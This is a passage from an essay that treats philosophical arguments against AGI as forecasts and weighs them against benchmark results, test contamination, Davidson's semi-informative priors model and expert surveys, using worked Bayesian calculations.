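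He did predict a limit for practical chess programs, though. To save time, such a program has to ignore some moves, and he argued that it would sometimes ignore the winning one, so people would always be able to win some games that machines couldn't. It also has to judge things like whether a piece is in danger. That depends on other features of the position, some of which depend on which pieces are in danger. He thought that programmers who kept refining their definitions of these features would end up with circular ones, and that the limits of such programs would then be a matter of principle.

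In 1967 Dreyfus visited MIT's AI laboratory and lost a game to MacHack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt, who later remarked that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player. The game showed that programs had improved quickly since Dreyfus described them, but it proved very little about the limits of computers. IBM's Deep Blue refuted his views on chess in 1997, when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, thirty years later than Simon had predicted.

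The MIT researcher Seymour Papert wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to treat as one: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit was close to what programs could already do. Papert pointed out that the first claim is useless to a researcher unless somebody says where the limit is, and he asked how much progress would refute the second. He also complained that Dreyfus judged all possible computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what one with a million times the capacity might do. In 1967, Dreyfus had argued that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could hardly be expected to move fast enough for ping-pong. Papert considered that a routine engineering question on which philosophy had no bearing, and robot arms have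 since played table tennis against people.

### What Dreyfus got right

Papert's reply is often convincing on the details, but Dreyfus was right about the main issue of the time. Rule-based programs never became generally intelligent, for roughly the reasons he gave. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, the AI pioneer McCarthy (1986) accepted that the account of the field's history Dreyfus later gave with his brother Stuart was approximately correct, though incomplete.

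Dreyfus even came close to describing what would work. He quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer. It would work naturally with patterns, concepts and vague similarities, and its individual components would have no simple job that anyone could describe. This describes a modern neural network fairly well. Dreyfus concluded that progress would have to wait for machines that weren't digital, but today's neural networks are programs that run on digital computers. He had good evidence that one way of programming a computer would fail, and he took it as evidence about what computers could do by any method. Papert had complained in 1968 that whenever one algorithm failed, Dreyfus decided that the problem had no solution.

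### Dreyfus and Searle as predictors

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) treated five well-known works on AI as forecasts and assessed how well they had done. They counted any falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction, including claims that something is impossible. The law of conservation of energy, for instance, predicts that no perpetual-motion machine will work.

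Armstrong and colleagues found Dreyfus's 1965 paper astonishingly prescient, and right for the right reasons, but thought he had pushed his claims too far. He had written that computers were near the limit of what they could do, and he hadn't foreseen that researchers would invent methods that got round the problems he described. Armstrong and colleagues were most struck by how hard it would have been in 1965 to know that he deserved a hearing, since he was an outsider who contradicted the experts. The scientists who proposed the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, which gave AI its name, had built computers and written programs, and they expected a significant advance from one summer's work. By every reasonable measure they should have been the better forecasters, but they did much worse. Armstrong and colleagues think the experts should have been less certain and should have watched to see whether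 the cycle of success and disappointment continued. They don't conclude that people should believe outsiders, who are usually wrong.

Dreyfus's score is not impressive by itself, because a critic who always says no will be right about most ten-year periods, just as a forecaster in a desert can do well by never predicting rain. But Dreyfus also said which tasks would give trouble and why, and he expected success with draughts and simple logic. He deserves credit for those details that a critic who simply rejected every claim about AI would not.

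Searle's argument is harder to turn into a prediction, because he said explicitly that a program could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing. When an argument contains no prediction, Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for one in the intuitions behind it. They think the prediction is worth stating even if the argument's author might reject it, provided that it is the most reasonable version and doesn't exaggerate an opponent's view or water down one's own. They also advise bringing out hidden assumptions. For example, Lucas's argument assumes that a real program is less like a person than like a logician's ideal system, which draws every possible conclusion at once. They extract from it the modest prediction that advanced AIs will have trouble with self-reference.

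From Searle's paper they extracted three:

- Philosophical progress on the difference between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Rule-based AI will fail, because its designers credit simple programs with understanding that the programs lack.
- Other things being equal, a project that builds AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies what the mind does on an ordinary computer.

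In 2014 they judged the first two correct, because researchers had moved away from rule-based AI, and thought it too early to judge the third. Their verdict on the first is generous, because the change of method doesn't show that philosophy helped cause it. The third now looks doubtful. The most capable systems run on ordinary digital chips, and nothing made of brain-like material has come close, although nobody has made the comparison the prediction describes, between two otherwise equal teams.

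None of this shows whether the Chinese Room argument is sound. To get the third prediction, Armstrong and colleagues had to assume that understanding is harder to imitate without having any. Searle's argument doesn't include that assumption, so if the prediction fails, he can drop the assumption and keep the argument. Deriving predictions this way is useful because it shows which belief a failed prediction would count against.

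### Material absent from training

Landgrebe and Smith predict from their argument that machines will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material. They expect the evidence to come from tests that developers haven't seen and that designers keep renewing. As support, they cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper about where AI models designed for step-by-step reasoning break down as problems become more complex. But newer systems have since done surprisingly well on some tests of roughly this kind.

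One of these tests is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. The Foundation keeps some of the games private for official scoring, and people can solve all of them. The best AI scores in the Foundation's own 2026 results rose as follows.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
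|---|---|---|
| March, when the test came out | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

In March, the best machines scored almost nothing on these new games, though people could solve every one. That looked like excellent evidence for a claim of "never", but six months later a machine had got more than halfway past the apparent barrier. Anyone who had taken the March result as a sign that the barrier was permanent would have had to explain that progress.

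The scores depend partly on the harness, the software that connects a model to a game and manages what it remembers. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company, and 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used memory features OpenAI had designed. The Foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison and says it isn't claiming that the system is AGI. From March onwards, developers also knew what kind of game to expect and could have trained their systems on similar ones. The particular games would still have been new to those systems, as they are to people who try them, most of whom have also played other games.

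AI performance in mathematics has changed in the same way. When the institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. Epoch later found many errors in the set and issued a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch now considered the tier too easy to be informative. This result also counts against Penrose's expectation that questioning would expose a computer's lack of mathematical understanding, at least for questions of this kind.

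On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean proof rules out gaps in the reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians have had almost no time to read the manuscripts, and nobody outside the company can run the model to see how often it fails. It is too early to count all 722 as discoveries, but if even a few dozen hold up, a machine has proved things that nobody had proved before and that therefore weren't in its training material.

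Landgrebe and Smith don't discuss any of these results. Their best answer would be that games and mathematics have fixed rules, while their theory is about complex systems, such as people and societies, whose rules keep changing. That would be reasonable, but their prediction was about new sequences of symbols in general. If they limit it to human affairs, it rules out much less than it did originally.

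They do offer some practical evidence. They say that code from language models has high error rates, ignores how the rest of a system fits together and too often causes failures in use, citing Amazon's outages of March 2026 as an example. But code written by people also causes outages, and they don't compare how many each kind causes for the same amount of work, which would be the useful figure. In a footnote they add that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully.

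### Contaminated and faulty tests

Landgrebe and Smith's main reply to rising test scores is that the tests are bad. Their leading example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A system solves a problem if its fix passes the project's own tests. The best systems reached about 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its staff had audited 138 problems on which a strong model kept failing and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct answers. OpenAI also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which suggests that the solutions had been in their training data, a problem researchers call contamination.

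The audit found contamination, which makes a system look better than it is, and tests that reject correct answers, which make it look worse. The auditors picked problems that a model had failed, and many of those failures were caused by faulty tests, so the 59.4% doesn't measure how far the scores were inflated. Most mistakes in an answer key also make a system look worse, including those Epoch corrected in its mathematics problems.

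A newer test, SWE-bench Pro, uses private code to avoid contamination, and the leading models scored only about 23% when it came out in 2025. Landgrebe and Smith contrast this with scores above 70% for comparable models on the older test, but note that the new problems are also longer and harder. Launch scores can also go out of date quickly, as ARC-AGI-3 shows.

They have further complaints, several of them strong:

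- Some commercial models could guess the wrong options in multiple-choice tests after researchers had hidden them, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions.
- A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in all circumstances.
- When one AI system marks another's work, it tends to favour long answers and is susceptible to citations and tidy formatting, whether or not the answer is correct.
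- Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result.

Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. A school that teaches only what is in the exam will get better marks without producing better-educated children. On their view, a fixed test can show only that a system does well on one sample of tasks, and it can't show even that if the test has leaked.

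These are good reasons to distrust a table of scores in a company's announcement. They apply less to tests whose contents stay secret, and hardly at all to a new theorem whose proof a computer has checked. Such a proof can't have leaked from an answer key, and tidy formatting doesn't help it pass the check. A model could still have found the proof in a forgotten article, so somebody has to search the literature.

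Landgrebe and Smith also concede that bad tests don't prove AGI impossible, a point that critics of AI often leave out. A faulty test leaves open whether an ability is present. They accept that models keep improving, though more modestly, on tests that resist contamination. They conclude that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but provide no evidence against its possibility. That is correct, so their case for "never" depends entirely on the theoretical argument.

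### The price of being irrefutable

Suppose that you give 40% credence to the view that computers can't handle new kinds of problem, and 60% to the rival view that they can. A machine then does well on a secret test. You think this result was ten times likelier on the rival view. (It wasn't completely ruled out on the first view, because the test might have been faulty.) You should multiply the odds of the first view by one tenth:

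$$\frac{0.40}{0.60} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{15}$$

Odds of 1 to 15 are a probability of 1 in 16, so this one result lowers your credence from 40% to about 6%.

Suppose instead that your 40% credence is in Searle's view that no program understands anything merely by running. Searle and his opponents both expect a good enough program to pass any test, so the result was equally likely on both views. You therefore multiply the odds by one, and your credence stays at 40%, even after a thousand such results.

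Searle's view doesn't make any performance by a machine less likely, so it is of no use to someone forecasting what machines will do. If you give software that can do virtually any cognitive task a 30% chance of existing by 2035, you should give it the same 30% whether or not you think Searle is right. The same is true of Ross's argument about calculators and Lerchner's about consciousness. An argument can lower a capability forecast only if it makes some performance less likely, and a machine that achieved that performance would then be evidence against the argument. Descartes, with his two tests, and Dreyfus both made arguments of this kind.

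A view that risks being wrong can also gain support. Suppose a machine has a 9% chance of passing the test if computers can't handle new problems, and a 90% chance if the rival view is true. If the machine passes, your credence in the first view falls from 40% to about 6%, as before. If it fails, your credence rises to about 86%. A machine's success can't count against Searle's view, so a failure can't support that view.

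Contamination fits into the same arithmetic. If a test has leaked, a high score is likely on both views and tells you almost nothing. Suppose for simplicity that a machine is certain to pass if the test has leaked or if the rival view is true, and otherwise has a 10% chance. If you think there is a 50% chance of a leak, the first view gives a pass a probability of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$$

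and your credence in it falls from 40% to about 27%. Doubts about the test make the result weaker evidence, but not worthless. A second pass, on a different test with its own separate 50% chance of a leak, would bring you down to about 17%. If the same company had trained its system for both tests, the doubts wouldn't be separate, and the second pass would tell you less.

Choosing the probabilities is the difficult part, because Landgrebe and Smith never say how likely a score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 would be if they were right, and one could argue for almost any probability. But it matters a great deal that people choose the probability before they see the score.

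### Changing the standard

Enthusiasts were changing their standards before critics had much reason to. According to Dreyfus, Newell and Simon's program played "poor but legal" chess, but it led other people to claim that machines could already play a good game. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. The theorem, about triangles with two equal sides, was one of the most elementary in Euclid, and Dreyfus found that Pappus had given the same proof in about the year 300. A recent example is OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. The model scored 99.9% in a harness with OpenAI's own memory features and 62.7% in the common harness, and the claim fits the first score much better.

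Critics change their standards when a machine does something they had thought it couldn't do. Chess was once supposed to require insight, but after computers mastered it, people said it had only ever required calculation. Such revisions are often fair. Deep Blue showed that a machine can play chess superbly without much else that we would call intelligence. But the critic's confident belief about what chess requires was still false, which is a reason to be less confident that the next task requires insight. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI's achievements were impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues see no reason to accept this reinterpretation over what he wrote in 1965.

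Landgrebe and Smith have left themselves a similar way out. They predict that secret, constantly renewed tests which developers can't train for will show that machines aren't intelligent. But they also say they are confident that no one can design a test that detects lasting reliability without becoming a target for developers. They can therefore count any failure as evidence for their view and dismiss any success as a sign that the test had become a target. To make a prediction that could turn out wrong, they would have to specify in advance a test they would accept and the score that would change their minds.

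## How to include an impossibility argument in a forecast

Someone forecasting AGI may think one of these arguments has perhaps a one in ten chance of being right. She would be wrong to put 0% on every date, as if the argument were certainly right, or to ignore it altogether. Research on catastrophes offers a method for cases like this.

### Arguments that may be flawed

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva, some people feared that it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Safety reports put the chance of such disasters at almost nothing. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how far readers should trust figures like these. Suppose that a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. That is the probability if the report's argument is sound, and even careful experts produce flawed arguments far more often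 than once in a billion times. If $X$ is the disaster and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, then the chance of both is one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

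One in a thousand is a modest estimate of how often experts go wrong. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In physics, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety case for an earlier collider in the United States after it had been running for five years. The case relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers can exist only on a planet that has survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

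Some reports call a disaster impossible. The probability of the disaster if the report's argument is sound, $P(X \mid A)$, is then zero, but the overall probability, $P(X)$, can still be above zero because the argument may be flawed. The same applies to an argument that AGI is impossible.

Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument can fail: its background theory, its model of the particular case, and its calculations. Lord Kelvin used the Earth's loss of heat to estimate its age at 20 to 40 million years. His estimate was far too low, partly because his theory didn't include the heat that radioactivity produces in rock, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected.

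This distinction is useful for arguments that contain a theorem, because a correct proof makes one part of the argument nearly certain and leaves the other parts as doubtful as they were. Gödel's theorem is about as certain as anything can be, but Lucas also needs a model in which human mathematicians can recognise that any given system is consistent, and most critics think his argument fails there. Guerzhoy's main objection to van Rooij and colleagues is about whether the distribution in their proof represents human behaviour.

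### Adjusting the forecast

Now let $X$ be the arrival of AGI by some date $t$, and let $A$ mean that an argument for its impossibility is sound. The first term of the formula is zero, which leaves

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) = (1 - c)\,F(t)$$

where $c$ is your credence in the whole argument and $F(t)$ is your forecast on the assumption that the argument fails. With the collider, the hardest number to estimate was the chance of disaster if the physicists were wrong. Forecasters of AGI already spend most of their time on the corresponding number, $F$, and often leave $c$ out.

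The whole argument includes the bridging premise. Suppose that you give a 50% chance to an argument's premises about minds and matter. If they are true, you think it 70% likely that they really do imply that no machine could have some human property. If no machine could have it, you think it 30% likely that some cognitive task requires it. Then

$$c = 0.5 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.105$$

and a forecast of 60% falls to $0.895 \times 60\%$, or about 54%. Changing only the bridging premise gives the following results.

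| Credence in the bridging premise | Credence in the whole argument | What a 60% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 30% | 10.5% | 54% |
| 60% | 21% | 47% |
| 100% | 35% | 39% |

The first row applies to Searle's argument as he meant it, without a bridging premise. Even in the last row, where the bridging premise is assumed to be certain, the chance of AGI is substantial.

To bring a 60% forecast below 1%, you would need to be more than 98.3% confident in the impossibility argument. Landgrebe and Smith's argument, as set out earlier, has five premises. Even if the conclusion follows from them, each premise would have to be about 99.7% likely, given the ones before it.

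For a fixed $c$, the formula lowers the forecast for every date in the same proportion. If $c$ is 10.5%, the probability of AGI by any date is at most 89.5%. The forecast reaches 50% when $F$ reaches about 56%, so if $F$ is rising by two percentage points a year, AGI becomes more likely than not only about three years later than it would without the adjustment. If $c$ is above 50%, AGI never becomes more likely than not.

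A probability of 10.5% makes sense even though an argument about what is possible in principle is either sound or not, because the number describes what you know. A mathematician can sensibly think the Riemann Hypothesis is 90% likely to be true, although it is either necessarily true or necessarily false. She would accept some bets on it and refuse others.

The method is not biased in favour of AGI because, as Ord and colleagues point out, doubts about an argument lower extremely high estimates just as they raise extremely low ones. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that AGI will arrive by 2100 because Deutsch's principle implies it is possible and companies are spending heavily. They should also ask how often such arguments turn out to be wrong.

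### Several arguments, and arguments that are half right

A second argument can reduce the doubt that the first one leaves. Ord and colleagues praise a study of black holes at the collider for giving three arguments, all of which would have to fail before there was any danger. The first was that any black hole would evaporate almost at once. The second was that a black hole that didn't evaporate would probably keep its electric charge, whereas a dangerous one would have to lose it. The third was that even a stable, neutral black hole would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, as the survival of certain very dense stars showed.

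An opponent of AGI could try the same approach. Five independent arguments with a 10% chance each would give a combined chance of

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

that at least one is sound. But the arguments against AGI are not independent. Most of them assume that no machine could get the same results by another method. Suppose all five depend on that assumption, you give it a 30% chance, and they are otherwise independent. The combined chance is then about 26%, and it could never exceed 30% however many such arguments people added. Some of the arguments also contradict each other. Menuge thinks people have an immaterial soul, while Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so his argument and theirs can't both be sound.

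An argument can fail to prove impossibility and still be right that AGI is very hard. Landgrebe and Smith may be wrong that nobody will ever find a suitable model of intelligence but right that current methods won't provide one. Suppose you give their argument a 10% chance of being sound. You also think there is a 30% chance that it is unsound but the difficulty is real, which would lower your forecast for some date to 20%, and a 60% chance that it is simply mistaken, which would leave your forecast at 60%. The overall forecast is

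$$0.1 \times 0\% + 0.3 \times 20\% + 0.6 \times 60\% = 42\%$$

If you had used 60% for every case in which the argument fails, you would have got 54%. With an argument like this, the practical difficulty may affect the forecast more than the claim of impossibility does.

The opposite mistake is to count the same doubt twice. A published forecast of 60% may already allow for the possibility that AGI can't exist. If so, it isn't $F$, and multiplying it by $1 - c$ would discount it for that possibility a second time.

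### Davidson's model

$c$ also has to change as evidence comes in. In his 2021 report, Davidson shows how to do this with one simple kind of evidence, the number of years people have tried and failed to build AGI. His figures are now out of date as forecasts, but the method is still useful.

Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Each year she hears only how much effort is going into AI and whether AGI exists yet. The simplest version of his model treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Pierre-Simon Laplace used a rule of this kind to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. For AGI, his rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's model, notes that by this rule, people at the Dartmouth workshop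 should have expected a 91% chance of AGI within ten years.

Davidson thinks this is far too optimistic, so he lets the user choose the chance of success in the first year, which he calls the first-trial probability. If it is $1/N$, then after $n$ failures his usual version of the model puts the chance of success in the next year at $1/(N+n)$. Each failure makes the task look harder. To find the chance of failing $n$ times in a row, multiply the chances of failing each time:

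$$\frac{N-1}{N} \times \frac{N}{N+1} \times \dots \times \frac{N+n-2}{N+n-1} = \frac{N-1}{N-1+n}$$

Almost everything cancels. Davidson favours values of $N$ between 100 and 1,000, based partly on how long other ambitious technologies took to develop.

This version of the model implies that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep trying. Davidson therefore gives some initial weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, 10% in his central estimate and 20% in his most cautious one. He keeps the weight small because most relevant experts think AGI is feasible in principle and because people are an existing example of a generally intelligent system. He might give a much higher initial weight to the hypothesis that turning lead into gold by alchemy is impossible.

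He says he increased the weight to cover the view that AGI is possible but needs so many separate breakthroughs that a hundred years of work would have almost no chance of success. So the weight doesn't measure his belief in any philosophical argument.

In one of his examples, "impossible" starts with 20% and $N$ is 100. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failed trials. If AGI is possible, the chance of that many failures was $99/163$, or about 61%. If it is impossible, failure was certain. Bayes' theorem gives the new weight on "impossible":

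$$c = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.607} \approx 0.29$$

The 16 years from 2021 to 2036 give 16 more trials. If AGI is possible, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$F = 1 - \frac{163}{179} \approx 8.9\%$$

and $(1 - 0.29) \times 8.9\%$ is about 6.3%. This is the earlier formula again, with $c$ raised from 20% to 29% by the failures.

### Why a more optimistic model can give a lower forecast

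The following table shows the results for other first-trial probabilities. The last row comes from the formula above and the others from Davidson's report.

| Chance of success in the first year | AGI by 2036, with no weight on "impossible" | AGI by 2036, with 20% initial weight on "impossible" | Weight on "impossible" by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 23% |
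| 1 in 100 | 8.9% | 6.3% | 29% |
| 1 in 50 | 12% | 7.9% | 37% |
| 1 in 20 | 16% | 7.7% | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 5.9% | 67% |
| 1 in 2 | 20% | 1.1% | 94% |

Davidson gives slightly different figures for a first-year chance of 1 in 2: 1.6% for AGI by 2036, and 92% instead of 94%. Either way, the forecast in the second column always rises with initial optimism, while the forecast in the third column rises at first and then falls almost to zero.

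The forecast falls because the most optimistic version, with a first-year chance of 1 in 2, implied only a 1 in 65 chance of 64 failures in a row. If AGI is impossible, those failures were certain, so Bayes' theorem shifts nearly all the weight to that hypothesis. The optimistic version still implies a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but by 2020 it has only about 6% of the weight. A version that implied a long wait loses much less weight.

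The 94% is not strong evidence that AGI is impossible, because the calculation compares only two hypotheses, one of which is plainly too optimistic. Suppose you start instead with 20% on "impossible", 40% on a first-year chance of 1 in 2, and 40% on a first-year chance of 1 in 1,000. After the same 64 failures, the probability of "impossible" is about 34%, that of the optimistic hypothesis is 1%, and that of the pessimistic one is 65%. The chance of 64 failures was 94% under the pessimistic hypothesis and 100% if AGI is impossible, so the failures hardly distinguish between a very hard task and an impossible one. Davidson treats the huge shifts at the bottom of the table as a strong reason to choose a first-year chance below 1 in 20.

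Davidson shows that a forecaster contradicts herself if she keeps the same weight on "impossible" however many attempts fail. In his example, Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that a red button can never make a sound, and a 50% chance that each press has an even chance of making one. He therefore gives the first press a 25% chance of making a sound. If he keeps his weights fixed after each silent press, he also gives the second and third presses a 25% chance. That implies a 58% chance of a sound within three presses, although he gave only a 50% chance that the button could ever make one. Each silent press should make him more confident that the button doesn't work.

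### Objections to the model

AGI was less likely to appear in 1957 than in later years, because some of the work depends on earlier work. Davidson accepts this and tries versions of his model in which people have to solve several problems, either in any order or one after another. He keeps the chance of success in the first hundred years the same. These versions then give lower probabilities at the start, but after 20 to 50 years they differ from the simple version by less than a factor of about two. So the objection is right about the early years but matters less for a forecast made in 2020.

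The choice of starting date matters more. If computers were too weak for AGI until recently, the failures of the 1960s are only weak evidence that AGI is impossible. One version of the forecast measures effort by the work of AI researchers instead of by years, and assumes that the number of researchers grows quickly. With a 1956 start, the weight on "impossible" rises from 20% to 33%, and the forecast for 2036 is 7.3%. With a 2000 start, the weight rises only to 25%, and the forecast is 12%.

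The model may also give too much credence to absurd events. One could count each year without the philosopher's stone as a failed trial and still end up with some chance of finding it by 2036. Davidson answers that such cases call for a lower first-trial probability, an earlier starting date and a higher initial weight on impossibility. That is sensible, but it means that the model can't determine the initial weight, and Davidson calls his own weights intuitive. He deliberately leaves out theorems from computer science and claims about physical limits, so anyone persuaded by van Rooij and colleagues or by Penrose has to account for their arguments by raising the initial weight on impossibility.

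A more serious problem is that the model's only input from each year is whether AGI was built. A year in which AI learns nothing and a year in which it learns to do half of all office work both count as one failed trial. If nobody built AGI between 2021 and 2025, the weight on "impossible" in the worked example rises from 29% to 30%, even though AI improved enormously in those years. Epoch AI also lists it as a weakness that the model ignores how close systems are to AGI, and thought in 2022 that this made the near-term forecasts too high. It could now make them too low. Davidson intended his result as a starting point for people to combine with other evidence, and one way to do that is to update on test results as described earlier.

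Epoch AI notes that small changes in the definition of AGI barely affect the model's results. For impossibility claims, though, the choice between the mental and capability definitions can greatly change the initial weight.

### Surveys that allow the answer "never"

The value of $c$ suggested by a survey of experts depends heavily on the survey's wording. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 of the 549 people invited replied. Those invited included people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association and some of the field's most cited authors. The survey asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to name the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that a machine existed that could "carry out most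 human professions at least as well as a typical human". They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

| Probability | People who ticked "never" | Share | What the answer means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 1.2% | The probability never reaches 10% |
| 50% | 7 | 4.1% | The probability never reaches 50% |
| 90% | 28 | 16.5% | The probability never reaches 90% |

The 16.5% in the last row don't all think such a machine is impossible. If $c$ is 10.5%, as in the earlier illustration, a forecast can't rise above 89.5%, so a person with that view would have to tick "never" for 90% even while expecting the machine to be built. Only the two people in the first row come close to saying that it will never exist.

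Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their averages. The median year for 90% probability was 2075 among those who named a year. Twenty-eight respondents answered "never". If the other 142 all named a year, counting the "never" answers would move the median to about the 60th percentile of the named years. The omission makes little difference for the 10% and 50% questions.

Respondents to the same survey also chose which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine. About 30 of them (17.8%) chose "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Yet only two had ticked "never" when asked by what year the machine would have a 10% chance of existing, so most of the 30 must have given a year or skipped that question. Some may have misread the option or used it to express general scepticism, so it would be rash to cite the 17.8% as the share of experts who think AGI is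 impossible.

Far more people answered "never" in an earlier poll, taken at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth. The organisers asked for the earliest date by which machines would be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 41% chose "never" and another 41% chose more than 50 years. The phrase "every other aspect" is very demanding, and may have made some people think of consciousness or emotion. On the same day, only 14% said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought.

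The format of the question also affects the answers. A person who gave 40% to "never", 35% to more than 50 years and 25% to earlier dates would probably have chosen "never", even though she thought success more likely than not. In the survey of 2012 and 2013, she would have ticked "never" only for the 90% probability level.

Asking about possibility separately avoids some of these problems. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people, mainly researchers on AI, philosophers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, so their questions were about consciousness. The questionnaire, *Forecasting digital minds takeoff scenarios Jan 2025* (2025), began with two:

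- "How likely is it that digital minds are possible in principle?" The median answer was 90%, the mean was 86.4% and the most common was 100%.
- "How likely is it that digital minds will ever be created?" The median was 73% and the mean 70.7%.

Dividing the second mean by the first suggests that the group gave digital minds roughly an 82% chance of being created if they are possible. The remaining doubt is practical. Respondents mentioned a catastrophe happening first, regulation, and a deliberate decision not to create beings to whom people would have obligations. A single question with a "never" box would have mixed these practical doubts with doubts about whether a computer could be conscious at all.

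Some of the respondents who doubted that digital minds are possible thought that experience might require living tissue. Another reason for doubt was that a theory nobody has thought of yet might rule them out, the kind of unknown that led to Kelvin's error. One respondent complained that "possible" could mean either logically possible or possible under the actual laws of nature. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take digital minds seriously.

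These answers can't supply a value of $c$ for AGI under the capability definition. The same survey defined AGI as AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks, and the median respondent gave only a 27.5% chance that digital minds would come before AGI. A respondent who thought computers could never be conscious would have given digital minds a 0% chance, but could still have expected AGI within ten years.

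## What follows for forecasts and risk if the premises are rejected or accepted

Suppose that a forecaster comes to reject every argument that AGI is impossible. She takes away the probability she had set aside for "never, for this reason" and scales up the rest in proportion. In the worked example from Davidson's model, the weight on "impossible" had reached 29% by 2020, and the overall forecast for AGI by 2036 was 6.3%. Without that weight, the forecast becomes

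$$\frac{6.3\%}{1 - 0.29} \approx 8.9\%$$

The forecaster's model already included this figure as its forecast if AGI is possible. Learning that AGI is possible gives her no information about how many years of work it would take, so her dates on that assumption stay the same.

The correction multiplies her forecast by about 1.4, whereas raising the first-year chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 multiplies it by about six. Davidson concludes that, in his model, a forecast below about 5% has to come mainly from an expectation, formed before AI research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years. Her correction may also need to be smaller, because part of his weight on "impossible" was for practical difficulties, which would remain even if every philosophical argument failed.

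### What a panel's forecast would become

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Its report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May. The median expert put the chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100 at 80%. Assuming the panel does reach that agreement, the median forecast for when is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

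The institute's definition is demanding, but it concerns only performance and price. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a system on sale to the public must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

Multiplying the experts' two answers gives a rough overall forecast.

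| By the end of | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

Removing every doubt about arrival would raise the overall chance no higher than the figure in the middle column. For 2050, that would be a rise from about 40% to about 50%.

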